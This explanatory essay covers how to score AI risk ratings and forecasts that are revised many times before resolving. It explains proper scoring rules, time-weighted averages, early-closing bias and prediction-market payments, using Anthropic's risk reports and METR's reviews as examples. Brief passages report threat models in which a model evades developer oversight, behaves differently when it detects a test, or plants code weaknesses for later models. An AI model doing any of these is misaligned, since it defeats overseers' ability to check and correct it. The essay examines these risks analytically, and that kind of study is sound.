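# Grading AI risk assessments that are revised many times before anything resolves

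## What is being graded, and why do revisions make it hard?

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised its published estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means that models act in ways their developers would reject. No catastrophe had occurred before the change, and none has occurred since that would show which estimate was right.

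A forecast can usually be graded once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can compare that number with the weather by tomorrow night. This is seldom possible with AI risk assessments, because the event in question may be years away or may never happen, and the published estimate is replaced repeatedly in the meantime, often after only some months. Anthropic, for example, expects to issue a risk report every three to six months. A grader therefore has many versions of an assessment but few or no outcomes to check them against.

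### Three kinds of assessment

A capability forecast gives a probability or a date for something AI systems cannot yet do. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will run a year-long research programme without human help. If that happens, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because things with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. For other forecasts, "wrong" can mean that events the forecaster puts at 30% keep happening 60% of the time, or that she misread the evidence she had, whatever happened afterwards. If she gives a date, such as "2028", she may mean exactly that year or the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and an arrival in 2030 counts much more heavily against the first reading.

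A risk rating is a company's published verdict on a risk, usually in words. The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gives four. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use the models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Automated research and development is rated "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The table gives no probabilities for these words, and the commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition. That makes it hard to say what would count against a rating. If "very low" meant less than one chance in a thousand per year, a grader could at least start comparing that figure with how often the harm occurred. Without a range,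 even a catastrophe would not strictly contradict the rating, because very unlikely things sometimes happen.

A risk rating can still be wrong even if no catastrophe happens. Anthropic originally published a rating of "very low" for the risk its models posed in February. After February, it found that its filters against help with biological weapons had already been off when it published that rating, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. It now rates the February risk as low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

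A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has much the same form, with eight numbered claims leading to an overall assessment. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs the arithmetic behind them. Anthropic splits the main part of the risk by type of misalignment, and treats each type as a product:

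risk = (probability that the misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

Most of the claims then argue, in words, that one or another of these factors is low. The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. Several later claims rely on Anthropic not having seen some kind of bad behaviour, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. The estimated risk can depend heavily on such a premise. To use made-up numbers, suppose a type of misalignment has a 10% chance of occurring and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. The expected loss is then 1% of the full harm. If the model can evade the safeguards altogether, they miss all of the harm and the expected loss rises tenfold, even though the estimated chance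 of misalignment is unchanged.

An argument can have a faulty premise, a faulty inference, or a missing route to harm that nobody thought of, even when its conclusion is true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage argument, METR (2026) mainly disagreed with one supporting step. It thought the tests of the model's alignment might be less sensitive than Anthropic supposed, partly because a model that detects a test may behave differently in it.

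Anthropic's reports contain both ratings and arguments, so one report can earn two different grades. For example, a company might choose a sensible rating but defend it badly.

### Grading one probability

The mathematics of grading is clearest for a capability forecast made once. Resolution is when the answer becomes known and the forecast can be checked. The question "Will this happen by 31 December?" can resolve "yes" on any day up to the deadline, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Lead time is the gap between the estimate and the event or date it concerns, so an estimate made on 1 March for that deadline has a lead time of ten months. Longer lead times make forecasting harder, so a fair comparison of two forecasters has to account for them.

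At resolution the grader needs a formula. The obvious candidate is to award the forecaster whatever probability she gave to the true answer: 0.8 if she gave 80% to something that happened, 0.2 if it did not happen. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, published by a large forecasting platform, shows with a die why this goes wrong. The question is whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster believes one in six, or about 17%. If she reports a probability *q*, her expected award is

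(1/6) × *q* + (5/6) × (1 − *q*) = 5/6 − (2/3) × *q*

which only ever falls as *q* rises. Reporting 17% earns her 0.72 on average and reporting 5% earns 0.80. Her best move is to report zero, which she knows to be false.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that removes this temptation: forecasters get their best expected grade by reporting what they believe. Two such rules are in common use. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. To see why it is proper, let *p* be the forecaster's belief and *q* her report. Her expected Brier score is

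*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what she reports. The squared term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The same kind of calculation shows that *q* = *p* is again the best report. Here are all three formulas applied to the die.

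| Reported chance of a six | Average award, naive rule (higher is better) | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% (the true belief) | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

The two proper rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1, where estimates of catastrophe tend to be. Metaculus compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Under the log score, the 99.9% forecast does better than the 99% forecast by 0.009 if the event happens and worse by 2.3 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, it does worse by only about 0.02 if the event doesn't happen, because no single forecast can score worse than 1. The Brier score therefore barely separates an estimate of one in a hundred from an estimate of one in a thousand, even if that difference matters to the grader.

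Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives fifty separate events a 20% chance each, about ten should happen. Forecasts can be calibrated without being informative. For example, someone who gives a 17% chance of a six before every roll of a fair die is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone predict which rolls will be sixes. Measuring calibration also requires many resolved questions, and few questions about catastrophes have resolved.

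### What goes wrong when the estimate changes

A fixed-event forecast is a series of estimates of the same event, made at different times. A revision is the change from one published estimate to the next. For example, a forecaster might publish three estimates of whether something will happen by 31 December.

| Date of estimate | Lead time | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
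|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 12 months | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1 July | 6 months | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 1 October | 3 months | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the event happens, the forecaster's grade depends on which version of her estimate the grader counts. If only the last one counts, anyone can score well by revising on 30 December. If only the first counts, the forecaster is judged on news that nobody had in January, and she has no reason to correct herself later. Metaculus weights every version by how long it stood, though it also has a "spot" score that uses only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. Whatever the weights, the three rows are not independent tests, because one event settled all of them. A grader who enters them in a calibration table as three separate forecasts will overestimate how much evidence she has.

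Ratings given in words have the same problem. Anthropic published a weapons rating of "very low" in February and later assigned "low" to the same month, so a grader could use either. Grading the published rating tests the company's judgement at the time, but the corrected one is probably the better guide to how much danger there was.

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who cares only about her expected score. People who publish a series of estimates usually care about other things too, such as looking steady or avoiding blame, so they may hedge or smooth. Hedging is reporting something other than one's belief to limit the damage from being seen to be wrong, as when someone who believes 5% publishes 20% in case the event happens. Smoothing is moving a published estimate only part of the way to one's new belief. A forecaster whose belief jumps from 20% to 60%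 might publish 30%, then 40%, then 50%, and an attentive reader could predict each step.

A badly built average can also create an early-closing problem, which gives forecasters an incentive to misstate their probabilities. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. If the grader averages only over the days the question was open, a forecaster can improve their score by starting near 100% and coming down later.

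It may be impossible to tell shading from sincere caution by looking at a rating alone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and that it had chosen "low" because of uncertainty. A reader who saw only "low" would not know that it included a margin.

Most of the estimates that matter here have not resolved, and waiting may do little to show which are accurate. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% in each reporting period, another puts it at 0.1%, and twenty periods pass without a catastrophe. If the periods are independent, the first assessor's estimate implied an 82% chance of that outcome and the second's implied 98%. The outcome favours the second assessor by a factor of only 1.2, and at three to six months per period, it took five to ten years to observe.

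Some ratings could not resolve cleanly even then. Anthropic's February sabotage rating concerned catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled" by the misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The rating has no deadline, so it can never resolve as "no". Several of the routes to harm are also slow, such as a model planting weaknesses in computer code for later models to exploit. Anthropic was mainly concerned with versions of the threat that would greatly increase the likelihood of some other catastrophe, and it gave a relative increase of 50% or more as an example. Sabotage that raised the chance of disaster from 2% to 3% would qualify. Nobody can observe such an increase directly, and if the disaster then happened, it would still be hard to tell whether the sabotage had caused it.

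Finally, the question may change between versions. Anthropic makes its ratings under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it means to manage catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic's list of versions, 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and three more followed by 26 May. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Along the way, the company rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old wording, as The Next Web recounts, covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new wording covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A forecast that Anthropic's models would cross "the novel weapons threshold" in 2026 could be right under one wording and wrong under the other.

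The sabotage rating has shifted in a similar way. In February, Anthropic listed "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. Its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), leaves out honest mistakes, and according to Zvi, the August threat model does too. The April report rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the reported risk rose within the "very low" band.

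A change of scope can hide a change in risk. Suppose the old definition covered three units of risk, two from misaligned aims and one from mistakes. If the new definition drops mistakes and the total is still three, the published figure stays the same even though the risk from misaligned aims has risen by half. A grader comparing the words Anthropic used in February and August has to separate the change in its estimate from the change in what it was estimating, and she can't do that by subtraction because neither word has a number attached.

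## How can a forecast that kept changing be given one score?

Most methods for grading probabilities assume one forecast per event, as Regnier (2018) noted in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*. A grader with a series of estimates must first decide how to turn them into one number, and has at least five options. She can grade the first version, the last version, or the version that stood on a date she chose in advance. She can use a time-weighted score, which averages the scores of all the versions, weighted by how long each one stood. Or she can grade each revision by how much it improved on the previous version.

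These methods can rank forecasters differently. Suppose A and B forecast the same question over four periods of equal length, and the event then happens.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | 30% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| A's Brier score | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B's estimate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| B's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

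B wins by three of the five methods:

| Method | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.49 | 0.25 | B |
| Last version | 0.01 | 0.0025 | B |
| Version standing in period 3 | 0.04 | 0.25 | A |
| Time-weighted average | 0.158 | 0.188 | A |
| Total improvement, starting from 50% (higher is better) | 0.240 | 0.248 | B |

Most people would probably say that A did better, because she was at 70% by the second period, while B was no better than a coin toss for the first three. A also has the better average score, including under the log score (−0.47 for A, −0.53 for B). But one event can't show that A is the better forecaster. If the event had not happened, B would have had the better average (0.41, against 0.51 for A).

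### What each method encourages

Grading only the first version of a forecast gives the forecaster no reason to correct it. Grading only the last version gives her no reason to be accurate earlier, and it makes comparisons unfair if one forecaster's last version came a day before the event and another's came a year before.

Scoring only the forecast that stands on a date chosen in advance gives everyone the same lead time, and a forecaster does best by reporting what she believes on that date. But the grader ignores the forecasts from all other dates, and the result depends heavily on which date is chosen. In the example, A scores better in periods 2 and 3 and B in periods 1 and 4, so a grader who picks the date after seeing the record can choose which of them wins.

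Grading by improvement requires a starting point, and the table uses 50% for both forecasters. If the grader instead starts each forecaster from her own first version, A improves by 0.48 and B by 0.25, so A wins, largely because her first estimate was bad. A forecaster who knew this rule would start with the estimate she expected to score worst. If she believed 30%, she would publish 100%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.70, and then get credit for lowering it. The same objection applies to praising a company for how far its risk estimates have improved since its first report.

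### When is the average proper?

The time-weighted score is the only one of the five that uses every version and can still reward honesty throughout, though whether it does depends on the weights.

Call the forecaster's belief in period *t* *p*ₜ, her report *q*ₜ and the weight on that period *w*ₜ. At the time she reports, she expects that period to add

*w*ₜ × [(*q*ₜ − *p*ₜ)² + *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)]

to her total. This is the expected Brier score of a single forecast, multiplied by the weight. If the weight is a positive number settled in advance, and *q*ₜ appears nowhere else in the total, she can do no better than *q*ₜ = *p*ₜ. The same argument works for every period, so the whole average is proper. Metaculus explains the idea by treating each day of a year-long question as a separate question.

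The argument needs two conditions. One is that the weights must not depend on the outcome. Suppose a period turns out to have weight *a* if the event happens and *b* if it doesn't. The forecaster then expects a score of *pa*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*bq*², and her best report is

*q* = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

This equals *p* only if *a* and *b* are the same (or if she is certain). If the weight doubles when the event happens, someone who believes 30% should report 46%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which one forecaster's score is multiplied by another forecaster's report. If the second forecaster always knows the answer, the weight is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so the first forecaster should report 100% whatever she believes.

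A grader can break this condition unintentionally, for example by giving extra weight to the estimates from the months just before an AI accident. Those months would have had ordinary weight if no accident had happened, so forecasters who expect this weighting have a reason to publish higher estimates.

The other condition is that each report affects only its own term in the total score. This fails if a forecast changes later events. A company that publishes a 40% chance of serious misuse may add safeguards because of the reaction, which lowers the chance and changes the score of every later version. A forecaster who cares about her total score might then choose her first number partly for its effect on the world.

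Even a proper average rewards honesty only if forecasters want a good expected score, and many want to win. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first thinks she has a 20% chance of winning, because she wins only if the event does not happen. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

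The grader also has to decide how to score periods when a forecaster has not given a forecast. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the research on forecasting tournaments averages Brier scores only from a forecaster's first prediction onward. That rewards people for waiting until the question gets easier. If A had made no forecast in the first period, she would have scored 0.047 instead of 0.158. Some studies fill the gap with the group's average forecast, but Schuler and colleagues note that waiting can still improve a person's score, because the group's forecasts usually get better over time too. Metaculus gives a score of 0 for any period without a forecast, the same as a 50% forecast gets on a yes-or-no question under its Baseline scale. In its example, someone misses the first of five days, then forecasts 40% on the second day, 70% on the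 third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. Her daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

### Should early or late estimates count for more?

Any positive weights chosen in advance keep the average proper, so the choice among them depends on what the grader wants the score to measure.

One approach is to ask when people will use the forecast. In *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021) value a whole history of estimates as

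*V* = ∫ *S*(*p*(*t*), *y*) *h*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the estimate at time *t*, *y* is the outcome, *S* is a proper scoring rule and *h*(*t*) is the weight on that moment. They suggest weights that fall exponentially for someone who must make a decision at a random time, when an early decision is more likely than a late one. The weight on each moment is then the chance that the decision falls there, and *V* is the expected quality of the estimate she will have when she decides. Equal weights suit someone who is equally likely to need the forecast at any time.

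This choice can reverse the ranking of A and B. With weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, A scores 0.232 and B scores 0.225, so B is slightly ahead. A's first estimate was the only one worse than B's. If the other three periods share the remaining weight equally, B wins whenever the first period has more than about a third of the total.

For some uses, graders of AI risk forecasts can reasonably give early forecasts more weight. A government that needs two years to build an inspection agency can't do much with an accurate warning a month before the danger arrives. But a company deciding whether to release a model next week mainly needs today's estimate to be right, and a grader interested in that decision could put all the weight on the release date.

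Schuler and colleagues recommend the opposite pattern, with weights that rise in a straight line. Evidence usually accumulates, so forecasting gets easier as the end approaches, and they think a late mistake therefore reflects worse on the forecaster than an early one. Weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would give A a score of 0.083 and B a score of 0.151, a much clearer win for A than under equal weights.

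They tested several scoring rules on data from a four-year geopolitical tournament with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. One reason they preferred the linear rule was that it gave "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, better scores than the other rules did. This is fairly weak evidence that the linear rule measures skill better, since earlier researchers had used a different rule, the ordinary Brier score, to pick out the superforecasters.

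The two arguments are compatible, because an early error may reveal little about a forecaster's ability and still seriously harm the people who relied on her. A grader choosing next year's forecasters might use rising weights, while one checking whether past forecasts helped anyone might use falling weights. Either way, the grader should publish the weights before the outcome is known.

No set of weights can capture everything that makes a changing forecast useful. In *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information*, Chambers and Lambert (2014) give the example of Alice, who is planning a ski trip for Saturday. A hotel room costs $200 if she books on Sunday and $250 later in the week, and a day of skiing is worth $500 to her if it snows and nothing if it doesn't. Bob, a weather specialist, gives a 50% chance of snow. If he won't learn any more, Alice should book now and expect to gain $50.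 If he expects to revise to either 20% or 80% on Wednesday, with equal chances, she should wait and book only if he says 80%, which raises her expected gain to $75. Bob's estimate today is 50% in both cases, so a score for that number alone ignores whether he expects to learn more, which Alice needs to know to decide when to book.

Chambers and Lambert show how to get Bob to reveal how much he expects to learn. Alice could offer him the right to sell, on Wednesday, a ticket that pays $1 if it snows, at a price of 50 cents. If Bob expects to stay at 50%, this right is worth nothing to him. If he expects to move to 20% or 80%, it is worth 15 cents, because half the time he can sell for 50 cents a ticket he values at 20. So if Alice offers him either the right or a fixed 10 cents, she can tell from his choice whether he expects to learn much. Chambers and Lambert combine many such choices into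 a single formula that covers both of Bob's reports. They also prove that two separate scoring rules, one for each date, can't achieve this. If one rule grades Bob on how well he predicted his own revision, he may be tempted to adjust the revision to fit the prediction.

### Questions that can close early

Many questions in AI forecasting are about whether something will happen by a certain year, and the early-closing problem affects them if the grader averages only over the time they were open.

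Take a question with two halves. There is a 20% chance that the event happens in the first half, in which case the question closes at the end of that half. If it doesn't, there is a 25% chance that it happens in the second half. The true probability at the start is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

The forecaster's opening report stands for the whole of the first half. How much it counts depends on what happens next.

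| What happens | Chance | Weight on the opening report, counting open time only | Weight on the opening report, counting the full planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the first half | 20% | 1 | ½ |
| Event in the second half | 20% | ½ | ½ |
| No event | 60% | ½ | ½ |

If only open time counts, an opening report of *q* adds this to her expected score:

0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

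The forecaster's best opening report is 50%, even though she believes 40%. The question can resolve early only as "yes", and if it does, her opening report is the only one in the average, so she improves her expected score by leaning towards "yes". Reporting 50% adds 0.150 to her expected penalty, compared with 0.156 for reporting 40%.

The repair is to divide by the full planned time and give the time after an early close a score of zero. The opening report then has a weight of one half in every case, and its expected contribution is

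0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

which is smallest at *q* = 0.2/0.5 = 40%. The second-half report should be 25% under both methods, because by then the question can no longer close early.

Any constant that the forecaster can't affect would restore honesty just as well as zero. Zero is a natural choice for the Brier score because anyone would get it by reporting 100% after the event had happened. But it makes scores hard to compare across questions. Someone who says 10% about an event that happens a tenth of the way through the planned time gets 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, which looks excellent. Comparing forecasters on the same question avoids this problem.

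The distortion can be much larger than ten percentage points. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that averaging a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, as some platforms then did, is not proper. In their main example, a question has a 10% chance of closing with "yes" after two weeks and otherwise runs for a year and resolves "no". The opening forecast with the best expected score is 74%. They also give 99.86% for a two-year question with a 1% chance of a "yes" on the first day and none afterwards, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, and the correct answer is about 88%.

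They found a pattern like this on the platform Good Judgment Open, in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's estimates started too high and broadly fitted the incentive, though they didn't think forecasters were consciously responding to it. This is only one question, and the crowd may simply have misjudged Thai politics.

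Forecasts of rare AI disasters are especially prone to this problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a particular kind of catastrophe, and the question runs for ten years. Her probability at the start is 18%. If the grader averages her score over the time the question is open, and the question closes at the end of the year in which the catastrophe happens, she gets the best expected score by reporting 41% in the first year. A reader would see a number more than twice what she believes, and honest forecasters would score worse on average than those who exaggerated. Rewording the question as "Will ten years pass without this catastrophe?" doesn't help, because it could then close early only on "no", and her best first-year report would be 59% instead of 82%.

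Grading the last version before resolution is even worse. In the example with two halves, the opening report is the last version only if the event happens in the first half. It is therefore graded only when the answer is "yes", so the forecaster scores best by opening at 100%.

The same bias can enter through the choice of questions. A grader who collects all the resolved questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" in December 2026 will find mostly those that resolved "yes", because the others are still open. Cautious forecasters will look bad on that sample even if they are perfectly calibrated. She could avoid this by grading every question only after its deadline has passed, even if it resolved early.

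All of this requires a planned end date, which company risk ratings often lack. A grader could supply one, for example by reading each rating as a claim about the twelve months after publication. But she would then be grading a series of different questions, and she would need the company's agreement, or at least a clear statement in advance, that the rating meant this.

### Paying for each revision

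Grading revisions by their improvement comes mainly from prediction markets, where many people take turns changing one shared estimate. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market scoring rule that works this way. Anyone may replace the current estimate, and when the outcome is known, they receive the score of their new estimate minus the score of the one they replaced.

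Suppose the market starts at 50%, Ann moves it to 70%, Ben moves it back to 60%, and the event happens. The Brier score goes from 0.25 to 0.09 and then to 0.16. Ann earns 0.16 for improving the estimate, and Ben loses 0.07 for making it worse. Neither can change the score of the estimate they replaced, so each does best on that one move by reporting an honest belief. Repeating the current estimate earns nothing. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that this avoids rewarding the same information twice.

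The sponsor's total bill is also easy to work out. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the payments for *T* reports add up to

[*S*₁ − *S*₀] + [*S*₂ − *S*₁] + … + [*S*_T − *S*_(T−1)] = *S*_T − *S*₀

where *S*₀ is the score of the starting estimate and each later *S* is the score of one report, with higher scores being better. Every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A market with a thousand revisions therefore costs no more than a single report that ends in the same place.

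This cancellation is a serious drawback when one author is revising her own estimate. A's four revisions earn −0.24, +0.40, +0.05 and +0.03, for a total of 0.24. B earns nothing three times and then about 0.248. Each total equals 0.25 minus the Brier score of the forecaster's last report. A could have published 0% or 100% in the second period without changing her total, because the next revision would have cancelled whatever she gained or lost. Paying a company this way for revising its own risk estimate would give it no reason to be accurate until the final version. If the question closes early when the event happens, the company would also have an incentive to open at 100%, because its opening estimate is the last one only if the event happens before the first revision.

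The rule makes more sense when different people write different versions. If an outside reviewer replaced a company's 5% with 10%, her payment would depend on whether the change improved the forecast, and she would earn nothing by copying the company.

When several people forecast in turn, however, someone who expects another turn may withhold information. Ban (2018) gives an example in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*. An expert gets a private clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and the answer comes out on Wednesday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has one high clue and one low clue can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert publishes her clue on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of learning the answer on Monday, which would leave her nothing to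 add. If she waits, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer herself on Tuesday.

Even a forecaster who will report only once can benefit from waiting. Schoenebeck and colleagues consider an event with a 2% prior probability and forecasters whose private signals are right 80% of the time. The third report improves the expected score more than the first or second, so a forecaster who thinks she would be first has a reason to let others report before her.

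One remedy is to reward later revisions less. Chen and colleagues proposed a discounted market scoring rule that reduces the opportunity for bluffing. According to Ban, their rule applies the same discount to both scores in each payment. Ban instead discounts each score by the date of its report. He shows that this restores prompt and honest reporting for a wide range of signals, but not in his own Sunday example, where the clues fit together perfectly.

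The difference is important for a single author. Under Ban's version, her payments still cancel until only the last report is left. Under a common discount, they don't. Suppose the grader multiplies each improvement by the share of the planned time that remains: 1 for the first report, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A's total becomes

−0.24 + 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0925

which is exactly 0.25 minus her time-weighted score of 0.1575. B's total is 0.062, which is 0.25 minus 0.188. Paying for each improvement in proportion to the time it has left to be useful is therefore the same as averaging over time. If the question closes early, the two stay equal as long as the grader counts the final jump to certainty as one more revision.

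## What have forecasting platforms learned from scoring updates?

Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and a platform run until recently by the research organisation RAND have all scored forecasters by averaging over time. Large prediction markets don't score estimates. The platforms' rules differ mainly in what happens to a neglected forecast, whom a forecaster competes with, and how scores determine prizes. Forecasters have found weaknesses in each of these rules.

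### How Metaculus scores a revision

Metaculus rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability given to what happened. The forecaster in the five-day example from Metaculus, whose scores averaged +27, gained a lot by revising. If she had stayed at 40% from the second day onward, she would have averaged −26. She also gained by missing the first day, because 40% would have earned −32 instead of 0, but that was luck. If she believed 40% on the first day, she could expect about +3 from saying so.

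Metaculus also uses a Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. In one of its examples, a five-day question resolves "yes". Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% for three days and then withdraws, and Cedar forecasts 20% from the second day on. Bailey loses 6 points on the first day, when the only other forecaster is Alex, whose forecast is better. Bailey gains 8 points on each of the next two days with the same 60% forecast, because Cedar has joined with a worse one.

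Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast, so Bailey's is 60%. Until March 2024, Metaculus divided tournament prizes in proportion to *e*^score × coverage, and a forecaster with a modest lead could win most of the money. Metaculus now adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Time without a forecast counts as 0, so the total already accounts for coverage without a separate term.

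Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* describes a hypothetical tournament with 30 questions. One forecaster earns +40 on every question, for a total of 1,200. Another is just as good but joins halfway through and totals 600. A third earns +10 on every question, for 300, and two others have negative totals. Under the new rule, the three winners get about 76%, 19% and 5% of the prize money. Because she joined late, the second forecaster has half the first's score and gets about a quarter of the first's prize.

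Squaring a forecaster's total score gives them some reason to gamble. A certain total of 100 becomes 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 averages 20,000 after squaring. This incentive is weaker with many independent questions, because good and bad luck mostly cancel, and Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough of them. Metaculus also gives less weight to some questions that overlap heavily with others.

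### Constant attention and copying the crowd

Metaculus thinks that scoring a single forecast works well when everyone forecasts at the same time. It prefers to average scores over time because it wants to give readers a current estimate, and averaging gives forecasters a reason to keep their forecasts up to date. But it concedes that a forecaster with good judgement may score badly if she forgets to update or lacks the time.

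Some contests avoid this problem by scoring forecasts on one date. *Metaculus Hosts ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* announced that the blogger Scott Alexander's 2024 contest would use a single snapshot of everyone's forecasts, taken on 21 January. Metaculus also relies mainly on single-date "spot" scores when it compares AI forecasters with people. These scores usually use the forecasts in place when the platform reveals the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts weighted towards recent ones. Metaculus has considered ranking people by their forecasts a tenth of the way through each question, which would reward early judgement without requiring constant updates.

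Metaculus also now lets neglected forecasts lapse. By default, according to Metaculus, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms or changes it. This shrinks both the gains and the losses from neglected forecasts. Suppose someone says 70% on the first day of a year-long question and never returns. If the event happens at the very end, she now earns about 5 points, instead of the 49 she would have earned when forecasts were carried forward. If it doesn't happen, she loses about 7 points instead of 74.

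Reaffirming also helps readers interpret an estimate that hasn't changed. If it stays at 70% for six months, the forecaster may have kept checking and still believe it, or she may have forgotten the question, and a dated reaffirmation lets readers tell which.

Time averages also reward people for copying the crowd, because a copier's forecast is always up to date and usually good. Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 12.9 and has repeatedly ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard. Sempere and Lawsen prove that when a platform scores people relative to the other forecasters' average Brier score, copying the crowd's average is never worse than leaving a question blank. Suppose two people say 20% and 60%, and a copier says 40%. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.36 and the other two average 0.40; if it doesn't, the copier gets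 0.16 and they average 0.20. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the question.

Copying can also make the crowd slower to react to news. Copied forecasts add no new information, and if the copiers don't update often, the old estimate keeps its weight after the news has changed.

Metaculus' main defence against copying is to hide the Community Prediction at the start of a question. This hidden period usually lasts two or three days, but in some tournaments it lasts weeks. The platform can also make the period count for half or all of a question's coverage. In a 2023 discussion, Metaculus acknowledged that someone who always copied the Community Prediction would still get a high Baseline total, and said that hidden periods reduce the problem "somewhat".

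The same problem affects tests of AI forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many test questions come from human forecasting platforms, so a model may find the crowd's estimate in its training data or through a search. A model that matches human accuracy may therefore only be repeating human forecasts.

### Good Judgment Open and the RAND platform

Good Judgment Open runs on software from Cultivate Labs, as did the RAND platform and its predecessors. According to Sempere and Lawsen, in 2021 Good Judgment Open averaged Brier scores only over the time a question was open, which creates the early-closing problem.

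A flawed scoring rule may also help decide who becomes a superforecaster, because Good Judgment recruits them from the top 2% of the site's users. Researchers have found that moving a crowd's average forecast towards 0% or 100% often makes it more accurate, but Sempere and Lawsen warn that an improper rule can make this adjustment look better than it is. They guess that the effect is small. In the original tournament, the superforecasters' forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of any other research team, so they would have won even if the flaw had given them an advantage of 10% to 20%.

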